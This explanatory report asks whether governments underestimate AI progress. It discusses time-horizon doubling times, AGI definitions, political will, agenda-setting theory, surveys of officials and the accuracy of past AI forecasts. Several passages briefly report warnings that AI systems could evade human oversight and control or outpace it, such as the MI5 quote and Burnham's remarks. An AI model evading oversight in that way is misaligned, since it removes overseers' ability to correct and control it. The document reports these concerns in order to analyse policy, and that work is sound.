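# Do governments underestimate AI progress, and does it stop them acting in time?

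## What does it mean for a government to underestimate AI?

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a committee of lawmakers that artificial intelligence (AI) could advance beyond human control. His office's summary of his remarks, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, describes the most capable AI models as advancing "much faster than anyone expected".

People often add the stronger claim that governments in particular have underestimated AI, and that this is why so few of them have made binding rules ahead of serious harm. This claim conflates what officials believe about the speed of AI progress with what they are willing to do about it. It also leaves unclear which aspect of AI they are supposed to have underestimated.

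### The vocabulary of AI progress

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, from writing code to answering chemistry questions, but not equally well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern "jagged" because a system that answers expert mathematics questions may miscount the objects in a picture. This unevenness makes progress hard to measure with a single number.

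One partial remedy is to ask how long a task a model can finish. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. The same model's horizon is shorter at an 80% success rate. Bengio and colleagues mean a success rate above 50% when they report that AI agents, systems that carry out several steps on their own, can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

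If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, its doubling time is d, and after t months it stands at H₀ × 2^(t/d). A rise from ten minutes to thirty in a year means a doubling time of about seven and a half months. Because d is in the exponent, a modest error in it can produce a large error in the forecast. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, put the doubling time for cyber tasks at eight months and later at under five. Over two years, a doubling time of eight months gives eightfold growth, and five months gives about twenty-eightfold. A government that planned on the older figure would underestimate the horizon by a factor of more than three, even if it had ignored none of the measurements it had at the time.

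Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary, and the choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It cites a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues that gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The median date for the full automation of labour, which requires that employers also put the machines to work, was 2116. A minister who says AGI is a lifetime away and a company head who says it is near may therefore be using different definitions. Often, though, they do disagree about the forecast, and Sarma and colleagues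 find that substantial disagreement remains when everyone uses the same definition.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The term appears in the official name of AISI's American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press story *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, published by WSOC-TV.

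Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement. It matters when extrapolating trends because past doubling times mostly reflect the work of human researchers, and the doubling time may shrink if AI takes over that work. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly accelerate dramatically in this way, slow because of shortages of data or energy, or continue at about its present rate.

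### Three yardsticks

The most obvious test is to compare what a government expected with what later happened. If a ministry expected frontier models to reach a ten-hour time horizon by a certain date and they reached forty hours, the ministry was wrong, and anyone can check this once the date has passed. But this test doesn't separate bad judgement from bad luck, since a forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance has not necessarily made a mistake when it occurs. Downing Street's phrase relies on this test, and taken literally it makes governments look less at fault, because if nobody expected the pace, then every forecaster and laboratory made the same mistake and there is no specifically governmental failure to explain.

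A better test of judgement compares a government's expectations with the best forecasts available at the time. Officials who expected slow progress while good forecasters were publishing faster numbers neglected evidence they could have had. But it is hard to tell which forecasts were best. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has few forecasts old enough to score, and that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Expectations therefore have to be compared with a range of forecasts. A government has underestimated AI if it plans for slower progress than anything in that range. Planning for the slow end of the range is a risk, perhaps an unwise one, but isn't necessarily an underestimate. Officials can also expect faster progress than the range supports, for instance by treating a company's boldest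 projection as settled.

A government can also underestimate AI progress in how it writes laws and budgets, whatever its ministers believe. Revising a law's technical thresholds every five years, for example, makes sense only if little of importance changes in five years. Sarma and colleagues argue that even annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They recommend tying reassessment to observable events, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects by themselves or automating more than half of AI research. A law with such triggers depends much less on guesses about when these events will happen.

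A government's forecasting gap is the difference between the pace of AI progress it plans for and either the actual pace or the pace in the best forecasts. It can have a gap by one of these measures but not the other. Suppose frontier models have a time horizon of one hour, and a ministry agrees with the best forecasters that the horizon will double every six months, reaching 16 hours in two years. If it doubles every four months instead, it will reach 64 hours, and the ministry will have underestimated progress even though it matched the best forecasts. Now suppose the law that governs the ministry's safety tests permits an update only every five years. On the ministry's own forecast, the horizon will grow about a thousandfold between updates, so the ministry has made a reasonable forecast without acting on it.

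### Political will

People usually put that last kind of failure down to a lack of political will, a notoriously vague phrase. To make it usable, *Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) defines it as the degree to which key decision makers give committed support to a specific solution for a specific problem, and breaks this into four parts.

Political will requires a sufficient set of decision makers, meaning enough people with the power to approve, carry out and enforce a policy, including those who could block it. One alarmed head of government is therefore not sufficient, except perhaps in a dictatorship. Post and colleagues give the example of American health-care reform, where a majority in both houses of Congress and a willing president were not enough because ending debate in the Senate took 60 votes.

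Decision makers must share an understanding of a problem on the formal agenda, the list of matters that officials have accepted for serious consideration. Two ministers can both think frontier AI is urgent and still want opposite laws if one sees it as a security threat and the other as a source of growth that foreign rivals may capture.

They must also be committed to supporting a policy. Nobody can observe commitment directly, so Post and colleagues look for signs of it: whether the government pays for analysis, whether it is ready to impose sanctions, whether leaders have made public statements that they would find embarrassing to reverse, and what the constituencies they answer to want.

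This support must be for a commonly perceived, potentially effective policy solution. Post and colleagues use this condition to exclude sham remedies, such as a programme that legislators approve but then underfund, or studying an issue "to death", which looks like action but prevents it. With AI, the sham is unusually hard to spot because a sincere official might also commission more research. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

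On this definition, will is an intention, so it can exist before any law passes, and it can fade. But Post and colleagues also count the capacity to carry out a policy as part of will, which they concede may be controversial. A government that sincerely wanted to inspect frontier models but had no engineers able to do it would then count as lacking will, when it seems to lack capacity instead.

*Understanding Change as Politics not Political Will*, a note for development practitioners on the British government's website, warns that "lack of political will" can be a convenient explanation for any reform that failed. It looks instead for collective action problems, in which everyone would gain if all acted but nobody gains by acting alone. Blaming a lack of will becomes circular when the only evidence for it is that the law failed. The four-part definition helps avoid this by giving signs that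 an observer can check before the outcome is known.

### How an issue comes to a decision

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon gave an influential account of how problems reach the government agenda, the set of problems that officials are giving serious attention to at a given time. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe his account as a theory of policymaking under ambiguity, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

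Kingdon described three streams that flow through government more or less independently. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, analysts and officials develop proposals, and the most successful are technically workable and easy to carry out. The politics stream includes elections, interest groups and changes in public mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, and someone can briefly join the three streams. Kingdon called the people who do this "policy entrepreneurs". They put time and money into a favoured solution and wait for, or help to create, a chance to attach it to a problem.

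In Kingdon's terms, a forecast of fast AI progress belongs to the problem stream. It can persuade officials that something needs their attention, but they still need a draft law and a majority to pass it. If Kingdon is right, correcting an underestimate removes one of at least three obstacles.

A disaster does not guarantee action either. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or near-harm that draws the attention of officials and the public to a problem at the same time. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reports Thomas Birkland's finding that such events do not automatically create an opportunity to change policy. Much depends on whether the causes are clear and whether organised groups are ready to act. Framing also matters. Signé cites Schiff (2024), who found that public attention to AI on social media led the attention of American policymakers when the discussion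 was about economics, but not when it was about ethics.

DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that scholars use the vocabulary of Kingdon's account without sharing definitions, which makes it easy to say after any event that the streams did or did not meet. The account also covers only how issues reach the agenda, and many issues go no further. Signé recounts that later writers added a separate decision window. The agenda window produces a proposal, or perhaps only a commitment to make one, and the decision window determines whether it passes. Party numbers and veto powers matter much more in the decision window. Signé also reports an argument by Khanal and colleagues that large technology companies now work in all three streams at once, drawing attention to some problems over others, offering their own products as solutions, and paying for lobbying and research. Some of the shortest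 AI timelines come from leaders of the companies that build the models, so officials' beliefs about the problem may be influenced by people who want particular solutions adopted.

### From attention to enforcement

Since an issue can stall at several points, it helps to separate four stages of government response:

1. Attention. Leaders give speeches, hold hearings, or set up committees and inquiries.
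2. Formal proposal. A government or legislator publishes a bill, a draft regulation or a treaty text that others can amend and vote on.
3. Binding rule. The text takes legal effect, and those it covers must comply.
4. Enforcement. An authority with staff and powers checks compliance and penalises breaches.

Burnham's new cabinet committee on AI, which 10 Downing Street announced with his warning, is an example of attention. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government promised to pass in the same announcement, is a formal proposal. It would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and it will reach the fourth stage only when a regulator acts against a firm that fails to report. But the bill covers cyber security, so even full enforcement would leave most questions about the control of frontier models unresolved.

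Voluntary commitments do not reach the third stage, however detailed they are. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for frontier AI in 2025. They add that most risk management initiatives remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legally required. Pre-emptive policy means binding rules, powers or preparations that a government puts in place before the harm they are meant to prevent, so a strict law passed after a catastrophe does not qualify either.

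### Believing without acting, and acting without believing

Sarma and colleagues observe that two decision makers may accept the same forecast and still reach different conclusions, because their conclusions also depend on their values, options, constraints and tolerance for risk.

Governments can accept a forecast and still do little about it, as happened with American pensions. Post and colleagues, writing in 2010, found that politicians of both parties largely agreed that the Social Security programme faced a future shortfall. Some favoured private accounts and others a mix of higher taxes and lower benefits, but neither plan could win enough support, so little happened. That forecast was based on the ages of people already alive, which makes it much more reliable than any forecast of AI. If politicians did so little about a shortfall they largely agreed was coming, a better forecast of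 AI progress may not lead governments to act either.

A government can also start acting without changing what it believes. Members of Congress had long recognised that the United States had more military bases than it needed, but each closure threatened some member's local economy, and that member would block it. In the late 1980s Congress had a bipartisan commission choose which bases to close, and the president and Congress could only accept or reject the whole list. Post and colleagues acknowledge that other factors helped, but they treat the new procedure as key to breaking the deadlock.

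An official doesn't have to believe a forecast of fast AI progress to prepare for it. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners draw up responses to a crisis over Taiwan even if they think one is unlikely. It can be sensible to prepare cheaply for a small chance of great harm. Belief also comes in degrees. Burnham called for an international agreement even though AISI had told him it remained "highly uncertain" in its view that AI capabilities could outpace human control, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

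Inaction is therefore poor evidence that a government expects slow progress. President Donald Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to WSOC-TV, and he has made winning the AI race against China a national priority. A leader who expected AI to improve slowly would have less reason to treat it as a race. He may oppose guardrails because he disagrees with their supporters about how to respond to fast progress. Showing that an underestimate held back a rule would require evidence that enough of the people who could pass it expected slow progress, and that they would have backed a workable version if they had expected faster progress.

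## Have governments underestimated AI progress so far?

There is little direct evidence of what officials expect from AI. Researchers have mostly asked them whether AI will do harm, whether the government should regulate it, and whether they feel able to make decisions about it, rather than how fast they expect it to progress. Their views on its pace usually have to be inferred from a speech, a budget or a failure to act.

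### What surveys asked officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships, with 524 respondents in 2022 and 504 in 2023. CivicPulse, a non-profit organisation, drew random samples from places with more than 1,000 residents. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds, in November 2022. The answers therefore show what local officials thought as the current boom began, but they are too old to show what officials expect now.

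Asked about 2025 to 2050, 83% of these officials thought AI would increase surveillance, 69% thought it would increase misinformation, and 62% thought it would speed up American innovation. On local jobs, 48% expected a decrease and 17% an increase. But when Hatz and colleagues asked how likely it was that their local government would have to make decisions about AI "in the next few years", 57% thought it unlikely and about a third thought it likely. Just over half (52% in the paper's summary, 54% in its results) did not feel informed enough to make such decisions.

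The 57% figure is the closest the survey comes to a forecast, but it's hard to interpret. Officials might have doubted that such decisions were coming because AI progress seemed slow, or because they expected the state or federal government to make them. The answer options were also 0%, 10%, 25%, 75%, 90% and 100%, so officials who thought the odds were about even had to choose a higher or lower number or say they didn't know. Some local governments, including Boston and Santa Cruz County, had already adopted rules for their own use of AI. Hatz and colleagues surveyed different people in each round, so their data can't show how many of the 57% turned out to be wrong.

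The survey is more informative about the difference between what officials believe and what they are willing to do. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in how officials expected AI to affect things like jobs or surveillance, although the share who thought its overall effect up to 2100 would be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Republicans and Democrats also had similar expectations about most risks and benefits but still disagreed about regulation. If the same is true of national legislators, knowing what they expect from AI will not reveal much about how they would vote.

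Appraise, a network of AI policy specialists, commissioned a shorter poll of British members of parliament (MPs) in May 2023. For its *MP survey 2023* (2023), the polling company YouGov questioned 108 MPs chosen to represent the House of Commons. Of these, 44% felt optimistic about AI, and only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The news site Verdict adds that 45% thought AI was developing too fast and 69% lacked confidence in the regulators. With 108 respondents, a figure such as 45% could easily be off by eight or nine points. More importantly, "too fast" doesn't show how quickly MPs thought AI was improving. An MP could give that answer because AI was improving quickly, or because the regulators were slow.

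Neither set of published results includes a date by which officials expected AI to reach any particular level, so their expectations can't be compared with expert forecasts or with what happened later.

### What members of Congress have said

Members of Congress leave a public record, so researchers can study what they have said without surveying them. In January 2026, a single author with a few hundred dollars of computing credits used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for every member's statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about an existential threat to humanity, and how far they saw AI as a contest with China. GPT-4o rated roughly 20 members as taking AGI seriously. For 151 members, the search found no substantial statement about AI.

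The count of twenty out of more than 500 members is weak evidence that Congress underestimates AI progress. The author checked some of the scores and found them reasonable but noisy. The standard for inclusion also seems loose. Representative Eric Burlison, one of the twenty, is quoted calling AI one of the century's most consequential technological changes, which plenty of people who expect no AGI would accept. Silence doesn't show disbelief either, since a member who works mainly on farming or veterans' affairs may have a view of AI and no occasion to state it. A member can also take AGI seriously while thinking it is decades away, so even perfect scores would not show how soon members expect it.

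The January review found no obvious party divide in who took AGI seriously, though most of those who worried most about human extinction were Democrats. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* compiled a separate database of statements and bills, and concluded that views now largely follow party lines, with Democrats mostly wanting more guardrails and Republicans a hands-off approach. These findings are compatible if party is more closely tied to what members want done than to what they expect, as it was among the local officials.

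In a later count, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) judged in November that 42 senators in the incoming Congress and 120 members of the House had made statements that took catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Claude again did the first grading, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators but was less thorough with the House. This total of 162 isn't directly comparable with the 20 members counted in January. The January count was of members who took AGI seriously, while Amram graded statements about risk, and he covered the next Congress, which has some different members. A legislator who fears that today's models could help someone make a biological weapon would score well on Amram's scale even if they expected no further progress.

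Still, members of both parties spoke more urgently during 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House roundtable in April at which Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, said he did not trust Congress to set sensible limits. He also worried that the technology would outpace lawmakers, so he evidently did not think AI was moving slowly.

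Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that by September, dozens of lawmakers were promoting proposals to regulate AI models after a departing researcher at the AI company Anthropic published a warning. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the article, said this was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher". If he is right, many legislators had never considered the forecasts. Some, though, had already questioned specialists in committee. At a House hearing described in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AGI that the whole world would have to deal with. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members.

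Others were unmoved. On 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans who dismissed such warnings as a money grab. These people rejected a claim about danger, which doesn't show that they underestimated AI progress. Someone can expect models to improve very quickly and still think that the models will stay under control, or that the companies exaggerate the threat to make money.

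### Dates and official statements

Legislators rarely give dates for AGI, but on 3 February 2026 a British peer said that most experts expected it between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. That is later than company leaders predict, but slightly earlier than 2047, the median date in Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers. The peer may have overstated how much experts agree, but wasn't expecting slower progress than researchers in general.

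The peer's use of the date is more questionable. After putting AGI some 15 to 20 years away, the peer turned to the present "global battle" and asked what the government had done to help small AI businesses win contracts. The peer had an interest to declare as co-founder of an alliance of such businesses. Even if AGI were certain not to come before 2040, the government might still need to start preparing now, depending on how long preparations take and what AI can do in the meantime.

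Other members of the House of Lords saw it very differently. In January, according to Parallel Parliament, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax called the arrival of superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. He asked ministers how they would keep advanced AI controllable, and quoted a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about future autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". At least one senior British official had therefore publicly raised the possibility, without saying when it might happen.

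UK ministers have left open whether AGI or superintelligence can be achieved. In a written answer on 21 January, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said that there was considerable debate and uncertainty about AGI, but that the possibility "must be taken seriously". Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records what appears to be the government's reply to a question in the Lords five days later. The reply says that the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it are both still debated.

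These answers are reasonable, but they can't be proved wrong, because they give no date and name no capability. A minister who takes AGI seriously might expect it in three years or in thirty. For the same reason, a national strategy is good evidence of what a government expects only where it says what AI will be able to do and by when. A government that publishes both a fast and a slow scenario can claim to have foreseen either outcome, so we have to look at its laws and spending to see which one it has prepared for.

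Government spending can reveal expectations about AI that no minister stated, and those expectations can be too optimistic. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the large technology companies, gives the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the programme because it hoped general advances in AI would produce new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate the field. The programme failed to meet its own goals. The AI Now Institute thinks the present enthusiasm is similar, because both relied on scaling up computing power and data rather than on new scientific ideas. One failure forty years ago is weak evidence about the prospects of today's models, but it shows that a government can spend heavily because it expects too much of AI.

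### The case that officials expect too much

The AI Now Institute thinks officials are overestimating AI progress again, as does Salvaggio (2025) in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, an essay for the website Tech Policy Press. If they are right, the usual complaint that governments underestimate AI progress is wrong.

They argue that AI companies need enormous investment, and that investors are more willing to provide it if they think AGI is close. The companies therefore suggest that each new model is a step towards AGI. Salvaggio thinks politicians are easily persuaded of this because they face problems with no quick solution and would like to be in charge when a machine solves them.

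AI companies also benefit from the lack of a settled definition of AGI. Salvaggio follows the term through a conversation between Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, and Ben Buchanan, a former special adviser on AI in the Biden White House. AGI starts as something that can do whatever a person can do at a computer, but better, and after several revisions becomes "systems that can replace human beings in cognitively demanding jobs", a description that Salvaggio says would fit a calculator. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has described something smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. According to the AI Now Institute, the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defines AGI by $100 billion in profits. An official who believes that "AGI" is two years away may therefore have accepted a claim that nobody could check.

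Salvaggio and the AI Now Institute also distrust the evidence of progress. The AI Now Institute points out that tests such as FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam use closed questions with clear answers, and thinks they are poor proxies for curing cancer or dealing with climate change. This objection has some merit, since a high score on a mathematics test doesn't show that a model can run a laboratory. It applies less to time horizons on software and cyber tasks, where the model has to do work that takes a skilled person hours.

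Some critics think the lack of binding rules comes partly from expecting too much of AI. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing AI systems affect people's lives, because it makes the AI race seem to have a momentum of its own. It says both the Biden and Trump administrations used investment, executive powers and regulatory inaction to push American companies ahead, and that warnings of extinction also help the industry by making its products look all-powerful and encouraging an arms race with China. Salvaggio adds that the promise of a general solution lets people put off particular decisions, as when they accept rising energy use in the hope that AGI will solve climate change. If these critics are right, persuading officials that progress is even faster could make things worse.

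The evidence about what officials believe is weak. Buchanan expected very capable systems soon, but he is one adviser. The AI Now Institute infers other officials' beliefs from their behaviour, mainly from government support for AI companies. But a government could support these companies because it expects AI to be profitable and militarily useful, without having any opinion about AGI. The inference has the same fault as taking a lack of regulation to mean that officials expect slow progress.

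### The AAAI survey

Salvaggio and the AI Now Institute both rely on a survey of 475 AI researchers, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In the survey, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. According to the AI Now Institute, 84% thought the neural network designs behind large models were insufficient for AGI. Salvaggio reports that 77% would prioritize designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

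None of these results shows when researchers expect AGI to arrive. The 76% were judging whether scaling would be enough, and a researcher could think it won't be and still expect someone to find the missing idea within three years, or within fifty. The 84% figure is also about methods, and the 77% figure is about what researchers ought to work on. So Salvaggio's title, *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, claims more than the survey figures he cites can establish. The claim may well have been true in 2025, and surveys of expected dates, such as Grace's, give it some support. His complaint about definitions also applies to his own evidence, because if AGI has no agreed meaning, the 475 respondents may have been judging different things.

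AI has progressed quickly since March 2025. AISI has sharply cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks, and the Los Angeles Times reports that during the summer of 2026 researchers at leading laboratories found development far outstripping their expectations. It would therefore be unwise to use the AAAI survey as a reason to expect slow progress. But this progress doesn't refute the 76%, because models can improve very quickly and still fall short of AGI, and some of the improvement may have come from something other than scale. If a company eventually builds AGI by adding a new method to today's designs, the majority in the survey will have been right about scaling, but an official who relied on them to rule out AGI soon may still be caught unprepared.

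Sceptics can also point to company predictions that have failed. The AI Now Institute cites an April 2024 report in which Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, expected AI to be smarter than any human around the end of 2025. In 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* still described systems that could miscount the objects in a picture. A government that had planned on Musk's date would have overestimated progress, but it could have rejected that date without assuming that progress would be slow.

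### How governments fare on each yardstick

The clearest signs that governments have underestimated AI progress come from Britain. Downing Street says that the best models are advancing much faster than anyone expected, which presumably includes Downing Street itself. Anyone in government who relied on AISI's earlier doubling time for cyber capabilities would also have expected too little growth. That would not necessarily have been poor judgement, because the trend may have sped up after AISI first measured it. Most statements by American legislators are too vague to check against what happened.

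There is no good evidence that any government expected slower AI progress than the whole range of experts did at the time. The peer's forecast of 2040 to 2045 was well within that range. The surveys suggest that in 2022 and 2023 many officials did not feel they knew enough about AI to have a considered forecast. Officials with no forecast haven't misjudged the pace of progress, but they will probably carry on as before, as they would if they expected little to change.

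Laws and budgets are the hardest evidence to judge. As of September 2026, Congress had not yet passed a law overseeing AI models. A belief in slow progress could explain this, but so could opposition to regulation or ordinary deadlock, equally well. A law or budget shows what a government expects of AI only if it includes something that depends on the pace of progress, such as a review date, a technical threshold, or funding that will be wasted unless the technology arrives. The Strategic Computing Initiative included such funding, and in that case the government expected too much progress.

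## How good were the forecasts that governments could have used?

Some experts seem to have expected AI progress to be at least as slow as governments did. That is a fairly good defence of governments only if experts were generally wrong too. In the main forecasting exercises since 2021, the typical forecaster underestimated how quickly models would improve, though some prominent forecasts overestimated it.

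### Forecasts that were too slow

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest to predict how well language models would do on two tests by the end of June 2022. The forecasters expected the best models to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, and 57% on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. The best models scored about 50% on MATH and 68% on MMLU.

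The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together AI specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events). The specialists' median forecast for when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. A Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026).

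AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In June 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the first two surveys against events. The 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 had given dates for 32 milestones, and they did well. Alexander counted six dates that were too early and six that were too late. The researchers correctly picked 2023 as the year AI would be able to write a high-school history essay. The 2022 respondents did much worse on the same list. Nine milestones came sooner than their median dates and none came later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

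The count of nine milestones early and none late exaggerates the failure. None of the median dates from the 2022 survey was earlier than 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late when Alexander checked in June 2023. Some of the individual answers are harder to excuse. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the survey closed, and it met five milestones that the researchers had put four to ten years away. The researchers also gave 2027 as the date for a poker milestone that AI had passed in 2019.

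Alexander suspects that many respondents hadn't worked out a forecast and chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty. Someone who answers "six years" in both 2016 and 2022 may therefore seem accurate in the first survey but badly wrong in the second.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has collected forecasts from experts, superforecasters and members of the public since mid-2025. Todd (2026) scored some of them in October in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd is a panellist and forecast faster progress than most. He expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above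 the average for each group on the panel, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd thinks he made two mistakes. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, because each is a doubling, so anyone who expects a fixed number of points each year will forecast too little progress.

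Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had already argued in public that AGI might arrive by 2030, so his selection may overrepresent forecasts that were too slow. But a long-range forecast about mathematics also looks much too slow. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher thought AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these in September 2026. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years, so the forecast has probably, but not certainly, failed.

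### Forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders have made some of the worst overpredictions. AI Forecast Ledger tracks the "loudest" public claims about AI, and by September 2026 it had settled five, of which four had failed. These were Musk's date for AI smarter than any human, computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five claims picked for being loud aren't enough to estimate how often company leaders are wrong. Todd judges them less harshly, saying that if they predicted something would happen in six months, it generally happened in six to 18.

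Academic researchers have also overestimated AI progress, especially in robotics and routine services. In 2016 they expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021 and handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022. According to Alexander, neither had happened by June 2023.

The best-known forecast of rapid AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows before the year ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but that his median had already moved to 2028.

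By the end of 2025, AI Futures Project thought AI was progressing more slowly than in its scenario. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower", and the new date for superintelligence was 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

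Within months the group changed direction. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Todd, citing the group's August update, puts actual progress at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. The scenario was therefore too fast overall, though closer than most forecasts. It was too slow on revenue. Its largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

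AI's effect on the economy has been much smaller than its gains on tests. Todd thinks he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Even on the economy, forecasters didn't consistently overestimate AI. Most LEAP forecasters expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The median forecast would have served a labour ministry reasonably well, but it would have left a ministry planning safety tests for frontier models unprepared.

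### What time horizons can and cannot show

Most tests are a poor basis for a long forecast because models soon get nearly everything right, and scores on the harder replacement test can't be compared with the earlier ones. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed its time horizon measure partly to avoid this problem. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR put six years of models on one scale by combining three sets of tasks, ranging from a second's work to a full working day.

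The doubling time depends on the years measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, puts it at 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues cut their estimates from five and a half months to between four and four and a half. Over two years, a doubling time of 196 days gives about 13-fold growth, four months gives 64-fold, and 89 days gives nearly 300-fold.

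METR also struggles to measure the newest models. In May 2026 it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Finding a 50% horizon requires tasks long enough for the model to fail about half of them, and METR has too few. Data were already limited for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR put that model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours that was probably noise. At an 80% success rate, the same model's horizon was 27 minutes, so officials could get very different impressions of its abilities depending on which figure they saw.

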